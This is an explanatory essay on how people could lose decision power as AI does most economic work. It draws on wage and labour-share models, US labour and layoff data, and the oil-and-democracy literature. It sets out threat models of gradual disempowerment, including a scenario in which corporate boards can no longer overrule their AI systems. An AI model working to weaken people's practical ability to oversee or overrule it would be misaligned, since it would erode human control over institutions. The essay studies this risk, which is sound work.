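# Keeping human decision power when AI does most economic work

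## What decision power is and why it has rested on work

Decision power is the ability of people to change what firms, governments and other large institutions do. Ordinary people have held some of this power partly because firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most economic work, institutions could need people less, and people could lose influence over them even if those institutions still treat them well, for example by feeding and housing them. Researchers call the slow form of this loss gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and human influence over the economy, culture and the state declines without anyone seizing power.

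Suppose one paper mill employs most of the adults in a town. The owner installs AI systems and robots, and within a few years the mill needs almost no workers. Because the owner is generous or the law requires it, every household receives a monthly payment equal to its old wages. By most measures the townspeople are well off, since they have the same income and more free time.

Now suppose the mill plans to double the water it takes from the river. Ten years earlier, the workers could have refused overtime or walked out, and a manager who needed workers for the night shift had reason to listen before they did either. After automation, the residents can still write letters, speak at the planning hearing and vote for the council. But the machines will run whatever the residents think, so whether any of this changes the mill's plan depends on the law and the officials who apply it. The residents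 may be well off and still be unable to change what the mill does.

### Explicit control and implicit leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep large institutions roughly in line with what they want. Explicit control is influence people exercise on purpose, such as by voting, buying, striking or owning. Implicit leverage is influence people have because institutions need their work, taxes, military service or consent, and it can work without anyone using it deliberately. An employer who expects to lose staff may raise pay before anyone asks. A government that recruits its police from the population has to be careful how it treats people, since the police may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

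Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more in economic life and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In their example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly out of self-interest. The coffee trade responds to these buyers because they have money to spend, and they have it mainly because they do useful work themselves.

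Explicit control often depends on implicit leverage. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works only if the buyers' spending matters to the seller. Even an election result takes effect through officials, judges and police, who use discretion and can refuse to carry it out. Still, voting depends less on work than striking does. Governments court pensioners' votes even though most pensioners have left the workforce. But these pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their example cannot show how much influence votes would have if hardly any voters worked.

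Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment. Slave economies, for example, depended on the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which relied on people have also seized their property, revoked their rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this reliance left people with some influence, and that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. If that is right, this implicit leverage limits how far institutions can neglect people in general but does little to ensure fairness between groups.

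### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The mill town is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less say in decisions. Across a whole economy, people might live well from capital, government transfers or a basic income while AI systems make a growing share of the economic decisions. Output would rise, and the economy would look prosperous in the usual statistics. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while the cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

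Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet even their basic needs. It could happen even in an economy with high measured output. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable. Or suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive because other customers pay more. Some goods, such as entertainment, could remain very cheap.

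Some people doubt that the relative form would be a disaster. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes some versions of the outcome that look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems. It also lists the view that such a future might be about as good as the alternatives, and calls the likelihood of any of these scenarios very uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends is an enormous loss in itself, even if living standards never fall.

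There is also a practical worry, even for people who do not value control for its own sake. The households in the mill town receive their payment only as long as whoever controls it wants to pay, or has to. If the owner's heirs halve it, and the council has come to depend on the mill for its revenue, the residents have little to bargain with. Relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment, but it removes people's means of resisting it, so their comfort now is weak evidence that they will be secure later.

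### Control comes in degrees

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a matter of degree. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them when the outcome is not already certain. Nobody controls the sunrise under this definition, because it happens whatever anyone does. Choosing the goal counts as much as reaching it, so a person who gets everything they ask for but can no longer form or revise their own aims has lost control.

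They list four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and replace those that fail.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans. The authors take this idea, "requisite variety", from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation.
- The parts of the organisation they rely on must pursue goals that fit well enough with their own.

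Since each of these can weaken separately, a person or group can lose some control and keep the rest.

Several parties can also hold control at once, at different levels. In the paper's running example, a delivery company decides which parcels go out and when, while its drivers decide how to drive and unload. If the company uses an algorithm to tie pay to the number of parcels, the drivers' options narrow; if the drivers form a union, their options widen again. Whether the drivers or the company is in control therefore depends on the goal in question. In the mill town, for example, a family may have full control over its holidays but none over the river.

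It also follows that one side can lose control without another gaining it. If an earthquake strands most of the trucks, the company and the drivers both lose control of deliveries. Chin and colleagues give examples involving AI. When people swamp courts with AI-generated fake evidence, or research journals with fake submissions, judges and editors lose some of their ability to do their jobs, even though no AI system has taken control.

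### Losing power to a few, or losing it altogether

People tend to conflate two fears about decision power. One is that power becomes concentrated, with a few people holding most of it while most others lose it. The mill owner who decides alone about the river is a small example. The other is that people in general lose decision power, including owners and ministers. Kulveit and colleagues note that the economic debate has often focused on concentration, and they ask readers to also consider that much power may in effect pass to AI systems. Their reason is that AI labour may become too fast, too large in scale and too complex for anyone to oversee closely.

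The second could grow out of the first. 80,000 Hours sketches a scenario in which leaders who adopt AI early benefit. A financial firm's AI outtrades its human rivals, politicians with AI advisers win elections, and competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. Officials do not understand the AI running key services well enough to change what it does. The board still has the legal right to overrule its systems, but it has lost the practical ability to do so.

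The distinction matters for alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what a given person or group wants. If the mill's AI does exactly what the owner wants, the owner depends on the town even less, so better alignment with the owner can concentrate power further. It also does not reliably prevent a general loss of human power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system correctly follows its instructions.

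The same distinction applies to remedies. Giving every resident a share in the mill would spread the owner's power if owners still control the mill. If they do not, the shares would give residents no control either. A law requiring a human manager to approve every major decision may keep a person in charge, but that person may answer only to the owner.

### What AI can do in late 2026

People still do most economic work. How soon that might change depends partly on what AI systems can do, and the best-known measurements of this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in about half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours or that it can replace a person for a day.

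Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. Their November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts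 had been much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long.

The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

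Workplaces are a harder test than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. There is also a gap on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

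AI is speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, runs at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The public therefore lacks part of what Chin and colleagues call the sensing step, which it needs to have any say over the pace of AI development.

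### Four tests for proposals

Proposals for keeping people in charge range from shared ownership of capital to laws that reserve decisions for humans. They are hard to compare because they act on different institutions. Asking the same four questions about each proposal makes them easier to compare.

1. What lever does the proposal give, and to whom? A monthly payment gives the mill town's residents money to spend. A voting share gives them a say in the mill, and a veto over water permits gives one to the council. These are different powers in different hands, and a proposal that makes people richer may give them no lever over the institution that pays.

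2. What else must keep working? Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can simply move the burden. If the state taxes the mill and supports the residents, their position now rests on honest elections, a capable tax office and courts that the mill cannot capture. The state also gains leverage over people who live on its payments.

3. What does it cost a firm or state that adopts it alone? A mill that keeps human managers in every decision may lose orders to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to be strong among companies, and they see a similar one among states that compete for military and economic strength. A measure that works only if every competitor adopts it needs some means of getting them to do so.

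4. Can people take the decision back? Chin and colleagues recommend handing work to AI in small, reversible steps, with a fallback in case the system performs worse than what it replaced. They cite the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and, by the company's account, did the work of 700 agents. Service on unusual cases then deteriorated, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could do so because people with the right skills were still looking for such jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make redundant, and after enough years of that, a company with every legal right to reverse its decision might find nobody to hire.

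## How automation changes what workers earn

A wage is a rough sign of how much an employer needs someone. Some economists who have modelled an economy where AI systems can do every job find that wages could hold steady or even rise. But in most of their models, the labour share shrinks. This is the part of an economy's income that people receive for their work. For example, if a town's total income grew fiftyfold while everyone's pay stayed the same, that pay could fall from half of the town's income to a hundredth of it.

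In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out how this could happen. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council of Anthropic.

### When compute can do any job

Restrepo starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. Compute means computing hardware and running time, and for physical jobs he also counts the energy the machines need. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

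X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

The Greek letter ω (omega) stands for one kind of work, such as checking invoices. X(ω) is the total amount of that work, L(ω) is the amount people do, and Q(ω) is the compute that firms assign to it. α(ω) (alpha) is the number of units of compute needed to match one unit of human work. If α is 4 for checking invoices, 20 units of compute do the work of five clerks, so three clerks and 20 units of compute do the work of eight clerks. If computers cannot do a kind of work, its α is infinite and compute adds nothing.

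The model's two assumptions are that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the economy's total compute keeps growing without limit.

The assumption that α is finite is strong, because many people would say that therapy or nursing needs a human being. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, so a therapist's work would have a very high α but not an infinite one. Firms still might not automate a job with a finite α, because it may be cheaper to leave it to people and use the compute elsewhere.

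Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. He suggests hospitality, literature, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. These labels concern only growth. An economy might keep growing with a fixed number of judges, but people could still have good reasons to want human judges.

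His first result is that compute ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, the rest of the economy could expand as compute grew, but the number of energy workers would not keep up, so each extra hour of their work would keep gaining value. The compute needed to do the same work has a limited cost, so firms would eventually buy it.

This is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. In *We Wont Be Missed*, his slides on the model, Restrepo considers the objection that AI could make bread and leave wine to people. He answers that the supply of bread would grow with compute while the supply of wine stood still. Unless wine is supplementary, an economy with plenty of bread and little wine would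 do better to put some compute into winemaking. AI and people could still trade, just as a very large country can make both goods and still trade with a small one.

### Why wages follow the price of compute

Once compute does some of the work in every bottleneck job, the value of compute also determines wages. Let A be the value of the output that one more unit of compute produces. A clerk whose work would take 4 units of compute frees those units for other uses, where they produce output worth 4A. In a competitive market, the clerk's wage therefore settles at 4A. An employer will not pay more, because it could buy the compute instead, and it cannot pay much less, because another employer would gain by hiring the clerk and freeing the compute.

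Some people can do several jobs. They earn most in the job that would take the most compute to replace, and Restrepo calls that amount the compute-equivalent units (CEU) of their skill. The general rule is then

wage = A × CEU

Supplementary jobs that nobody automates pay less than the cost of the compute that could do them. If a portrait painter earned more than that, somebody would use the compute instead. Restrepo thinks such work could leave large parts of today's labour market unchanged, with stable jobs but no rising pay.

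The labour share follows from simple arithmetic. Take an economy with one skill and H workers. Divide its total compute by the amount needed to replace one worker, and call the result M, the number of human-equivalents that the compute is worth. Each worker and each human-equivalent of compute now earns the same, so the labour share is

H/(H + M)

When M equals H, workers receive half of all income. When M is nine times H, they receive 10%, and when it is 99 times H, they receive 1%. All H people work in each case, and their wage stays the same. But output is fifty times as large in the last case as in the first, and nearly all of the increase goes to the owners of the compute. Supplementary jobs do not prevent the fall in workers' share, because their pay is capped too.

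Wages could rise while the labour share falls. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes both people and compute more productive. Each worker then earns more every year, but compute also grows, and the labour share still approaches zero.

How far off this is depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers in early 2023. On those figures, the computers matched at most 100,000 brains, a tiny number next to the world's billions of people. He also cites a long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴, which would make human brainpower negligible. But brains are only a rough guide, because a computer may need far fewer calculations than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for sums.

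Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before AGI. In this thought experiment, a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces as much as such a group did before AGI. In an efficient economy, the move cannot raise total output, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much as they did before AGI. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or minerals, people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them.

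### Wages can collapse before automation is complete

These results describe where the economy ends up. For the transition, Restrepo distinguishes two extremes. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job only once they can spare the compute, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms lack only the algorithm, they automate the job as soon as someone finds it. Pay in an occupation can then drop suddenly, and it must drop when machines learn the last task that only people in that occupation could do, because those workers lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable.

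In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank all tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a rising threshold. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. But it also makes the economy more productive and encourages investment, and more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages rise or fall depending on whether investment or automation moves faster.

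Workers can stop being scarce while there are still tasks that only they can do. If an economy has K units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do K/(1 + K) of all tasks. With ten units per worker, that is about 91%. In the paper's illustration of this case, total pay climbs steeply until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then falls by about 85%. A rising wage is therefore poor evidence that workers are safe, since it may soon collapse.

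Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
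| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, automation at first proceeds faster than investment. Capital then catches up, labor becomes scarce again and wages recover. But nine years is a long time to wait for that recovery, and because the model has a single representative household, it cannot show which households would get through those years.

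If there will always be some tasks that machines cannot do, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Limited natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks still need people.

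They also consider how societies could respond. Slowing automation could raise pay considerably but would cause a growing loss of output. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. If there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

### Could demand for human work hold up the share?

People might create such jobs without any law, by preferring things that other people make or do. Part of the appeal of a concert, for example, is that humans perform it. The economist Philip Trammell examines this preference in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He shows how powerful the preference could be, but argues that it will probably not be enough.

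His example is a person whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work, such as live concerts, that the person enjoys. Machine-made goods can give at most 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so the taste for human work is weak. But K grows as machines multiply, while the number of people stays the same. If L stays at 1, the person spends about 12% of their budget on human work when K is 2, about half when K is 5 and about 99% when K is 10, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them.

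Trammell's main objection is that machine-made goods are not all alike, and that inventors keep adding new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than 20% today, because rivals invented hundreds of new drinks. If they had only produced more of one other drink, people would have tired of it and Coke would have kept its value. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers, but people now spend it on cars and phones.

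Time is another obstacle. Going to a play means giving up something else that evening, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may skip the play even when the ticket is free. Other goods, such as land and minerals, could also stay scarce, and contests fought with weapons or lawyers could absorb unlimited spending. Pay in arts, entertainment and recreation also starts from a low base, at less than 0.6% of US output.

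History offers some support for this pessimism. The Forethought essay cites research by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Yet as the country has become much richer, its labour share has fallen, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

None of this is conclusive, and Trammell describes the essay as a collection of arguments of varying rigour. People may care about human company in a way that they don't care about a brand of soda. They still pay more to watch humans play chess, for example, though computers have long beaten the best players. But this taste may not help most workers, even if it persists. Restrepo notes in his slides that a form of art everyone considered priceless would pay rising wages only to a select few, and Trammell accepts that a few star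 entertainers could keep the overall labour share up while everyone else's pay became negligible. That would do little for ordinary people's leverage, because nobody depends on a famous singer the way hospitals depend on nurses, whose strikes force them to cancel operations.

### Weak points in the model

Restrepo's argument that workers cannot end up poorer compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), researchers at MIT and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, point out in their response, *Discussion*, that today's workers start from partial automation and that it is unclear whether they would gain from the rest of the transition. Korinek and Suh's model shows how workers could be no worse off than without automation and still be much poorer than they are now. Its starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units. After the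 collapse the wage is 0.5, nearly two-thirds lower, which is also what people would earn with no automation.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether employers would keep paying people what their work is worth. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, but if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules for who receives what, and people might then depend on transfers. Even the modest wage in the model therefore requires that workers still have some protection against those who own the compute.

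The other doubts concern timing. Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, while Thompson and colleagues note that progress in chips has slowed. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that, for many tasks computer vision systems could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate covers only one older type of AI, and the rapid progress that METR has measured since then makes it a weak basis for forecasts about today's models. It does show that a machine can be able to do a job many years before an employer has a reason to buy it.

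In their survey of research on growth under advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are and what kinds of technology people develop. The models more consistently predict that labour's share of income would fall if machines could do everything.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas tests the reassuring idea that firms will always need customers who earn wages. He imagines an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, the owners can eat only so much, and most of the machines stand idle. In a numerical version, the labour share drops from 60% to 5% and output falls by nearly half. But Imas thinks the conditions for such a fall are too extreme to hold in practice, since owners could invest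 their money or find new things to buy, and governments would probably step in. If he is right, an economy can grow while selling very little to ordinary people, and their spending would not protect their influence.

### What the US labour share shows so far

The labour share in the United States fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. The most recent figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 52.7% for the third quarter.

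The Bureau calculates the labour share by dividing what businesses outside farming pay for work, including benefits, by the value of what they produce. The rest goes to profits, interest, rent and other income from property. The share combines the pay of everyone in these businesses, from chief executives to cleaners, so it cannot show how labour income is distributed. The Bureau also revises the share. Indeed Hiring Lab reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the figure as 53.7% by August. The drop of 0.1 points between the second and third quarters is smaller than that revision.

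Pay did not fall along with workers' share of income. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. This is the same pattern as in Restrepo's model, on a very small scale.

But AI cannot explain most of the decline. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and had fallen by around ten points by 2010, more than a decade before chatbots brought generative AI to the public in late 2022. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. The recent drop also has other likely causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom and come from older kinds of automation, capital spending and slower hiring after the pandemic. Daco also sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50%.

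The long decline in the labour share is evidence against the idea that economies always return to roughly the same split between labour and capital. Capital's share of income has been rising for decades, even with machines that could do far less than today's AI.

### Early effects on jobs

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, the effect should appear in employment before it appears in national income. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a count by the investment bank Goldman Sachs of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, against 319,000 additional construction jobs from building data centres.

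The layoff count and the construction figure measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would mean little. According to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman Sachs's report, the layoff count starts in May 2023 and includes only cuts that a company publicly attributed to AI. A company may name AI to impress investors, or it may quietly stop hiring and never be counted. The construction figure estimates how far employment has risen above its normal trend, and these jobs may disappear once the data centres are finished.

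Both are small in a workforce of more than 150 million, and the layoffs have slowed. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies attributed only about 1,200 job cuts to AI in October 2026. Goldman's analysts find the effects mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

Young people seem to feel the effects of AI on jobs first. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been (Faisal 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). This effect is far larger than Goldman Sachs's layoff count suggests, but both figures can be right, because a firm can employ fewer young people by not recruiting graduates, without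 laying anyone off. But the 19% figure depends on the researchers' estimate of what would have happened without AI, and technology firms had other reasons to hire less after the pandemic.

A larger wave of job losses may still come. Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and it found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, employment figures from good years will understate how many workers firms could already do without. Goldman also forecasts that displacement will have a larger effect after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

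### Income figures and decision power

In Restrepo's AGI economy, the labour share would come close to measuring how much power workers have. The contributions of people and compute add up, so if everyone stopped working, output would fall by exactly the labour share. With a share of 1%, a general strike would reduce output by 1%, and a strike by half the workforce would reduce it by 0.5%. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

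In today's economy, machines still need people to run, repair and direct them, so if everyone stopped working, output would fall to almost nothing, even though workers receive only about half of the income. But the labour share could also be 53% in an economy where most production would continue without workers. Workers could therefore lose most of their power to stop production while the official labour share barely changed.

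The figure can also fall for reasons that have little to do with how much firms need people. Higher monopoly profits would lower it, for example, even though the monopoly's workers could still shut the company down. Leverage also varies enormously between groups. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of national income, but they could ground planes by refusing to work.

Strikes and mass resignations would give more direct evidence of workers' leverage. Researchers could measure how much of the work continued, for how long, and how quickly the employer found replacements, human or otherwise. If AI is eroding that leverage, strikes should stop less of the work than they once did, even in firms where pay has not fallen. Changes in hiring are also informative because they affect whether a firm could later go back to human workers.

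Wage and employment figures also leave out the leverage people have as taxpayers, soldiers and voters. A falling labour share would affect governments too, even if every worker kept their job, because much of their revenue comes from wages.

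## What governments do when they need citizens less

A government that no longer relied on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials could safely ignore them more often. Some governments are already in a partly similar position because they rely on oil revenue, and political scientists have debated for decades how that revenue affects them.

### Why rulers had to bargain

Rulers in early modern Europe needed money for wars, and people who had money could hide it or move it elsewhere, so bargaining with them was often easier than using force. Charles Tilly and other scholars of England and France in this period have argued that demands for representation grew out of the crown's attempts to raise taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes the reverse case, a "taxation effect" in which a government with enough oil money taxes its people lightly or not at all, so they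 have less reason to demand a say.

Taxation does not always lead people to demand democracy. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little sign that it did so in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but did not create pressure for democracy.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers extend the vote to avoid revolution. People who can threaten a revolt this year may be unable to do so in ten years, so they have little reason to trust a ruler's promise to treat them better. Giving them the vote makes the promise harder to break, because the vote outlasts the crisis. On this view, democratic institutions preserve some of the power people had when they could threaten revolt. The institutions may keep working after that threat has gone, but the theory gives no guarantee of how long.

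### What AI could replace

Governments raise far more from people than from companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. If pay shrank as a share of the economy, governments would have to raise much more from the companies that own or use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to give its citizens representation. Such a state would also have to keep the support of a few large companies, which might gain some of the bargaining power that taxpayers lost.

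Governments also depend on security forces. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* describes a study of China in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which found that local unrest led governments to buy facial-recognition AI and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Police officers still had to act on the results. But a government that can identify organisers early needs fewer officers, and weapons that work without soldiers would leave fewer people who could refuse an order.

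Governments may find it harder to do without officials. US state and local governments employ almost 18 million people, or 11% of the nonfarm workforce, according to the Volcker Alliance's *AI in Government* (2025), and their offices are adopting AI slowly. Any of these people can delay an order, leak it or resign over it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence would not produce a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, some officials will keep the power to obstruct, though a government might need far fewer of them.

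### The intelligence curse

In April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this worry the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Their model is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens' work.

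Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and affect who stays in power. States build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology firms offer free meals and laundry because skilled staff could leave for a competitor. Once AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of organisation lose the financial reason to invest in people. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, for example, but the state would have less reason to pay for the school.

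They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to run the army and the civil service.

A simple calculation shows when schooling pays for a ruler who cares only about revenue. An extra year of school is worth funding if

t × W × D + V > C

Here t is the tax rate, W is the amount the extra year adds to a person's annual pay, and C is what the year costs the state. D converts a stream of future payments into its value today, so it is smaller if the payments stop early or if the ruler could earn more by investing elsewhere. V is every other benefit to the ruler, such as parents' votes or soldiers who can use complex equipment.

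Suppose the year costs $10,000, adds $4,000 to annual pay, and the tax rate is 30%. The state then collects an extra $1,200 a year. Leaving V at zero gives these results:

| What the ruler expects | Value today of the extra tax | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years of work, with 5% available on other investments | $20,600 | Pays twice over |
| The same, but schooling adds only half as much to pay | $10,300 | Barely pays |
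| The same as the first row, but AI wipes out the pay gain after 10 years | $9,300 | Loses money |
| 40 years of work, but data centres return 15% | $8,000 | Loses money |

In the last case schooling is as useful to the student as in the first. The ruler simply has something better to buy.

The calculation also exposes a gap in the intelligence curse argument, because a state could still have a financial reason to educate citizens who had lost their bargaining power. The return on schooling depends on how much it adds to pay, not on labour's share of the economy. In Restrepo's model, wages hold up and better skills still earn more, so a school year could pay for itself even if workers received 1% of all income. It would stop paying for itself if wages collapsed, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. But even if schooling still paid for itself, a government that drew only 1% of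 its revenue from citizens could lose all of it in a tax strike with little effect on its budget.

V, the political value of schooling to the government, can also outweigh the other terms. An elected government that closes schools may lose the next election, however little the schools return in tax. For a dictator, V might be negative, since educated people may organise against the regime.

### What oil has done to democracy

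Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Countries with large fuel exports, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later than their income, religion, earlier politics and OECD membership would predict. When the oil measure rose by one standard deviation, democracy fell by 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points.

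The loss was smaller in countries that were already richer. Ross modelled a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. It loses 0.93 points if its initial income is $800 per person, and 0.16 if it is $8,000.

Other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea that a government's need for people matters, because farming employs many people and brings less money directly to the state. Ross also describes two other ways oil could lead to dictatorship. Governments can spend the money on patronage or internal security, and oil wealth may fail to bring the education and specialised jobs that tend to accompany democracy.

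He reported in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that in effect compares each country with its own past. Oil states might therefore have been undemocratic for some older reason, such as their colonial history.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in 2011, concluding from data that reached back to 1800 that there was no resource curse. In their main model, which covered 163 countries up to 2006 and controlled for lasting differences between them, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals individually. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of these countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

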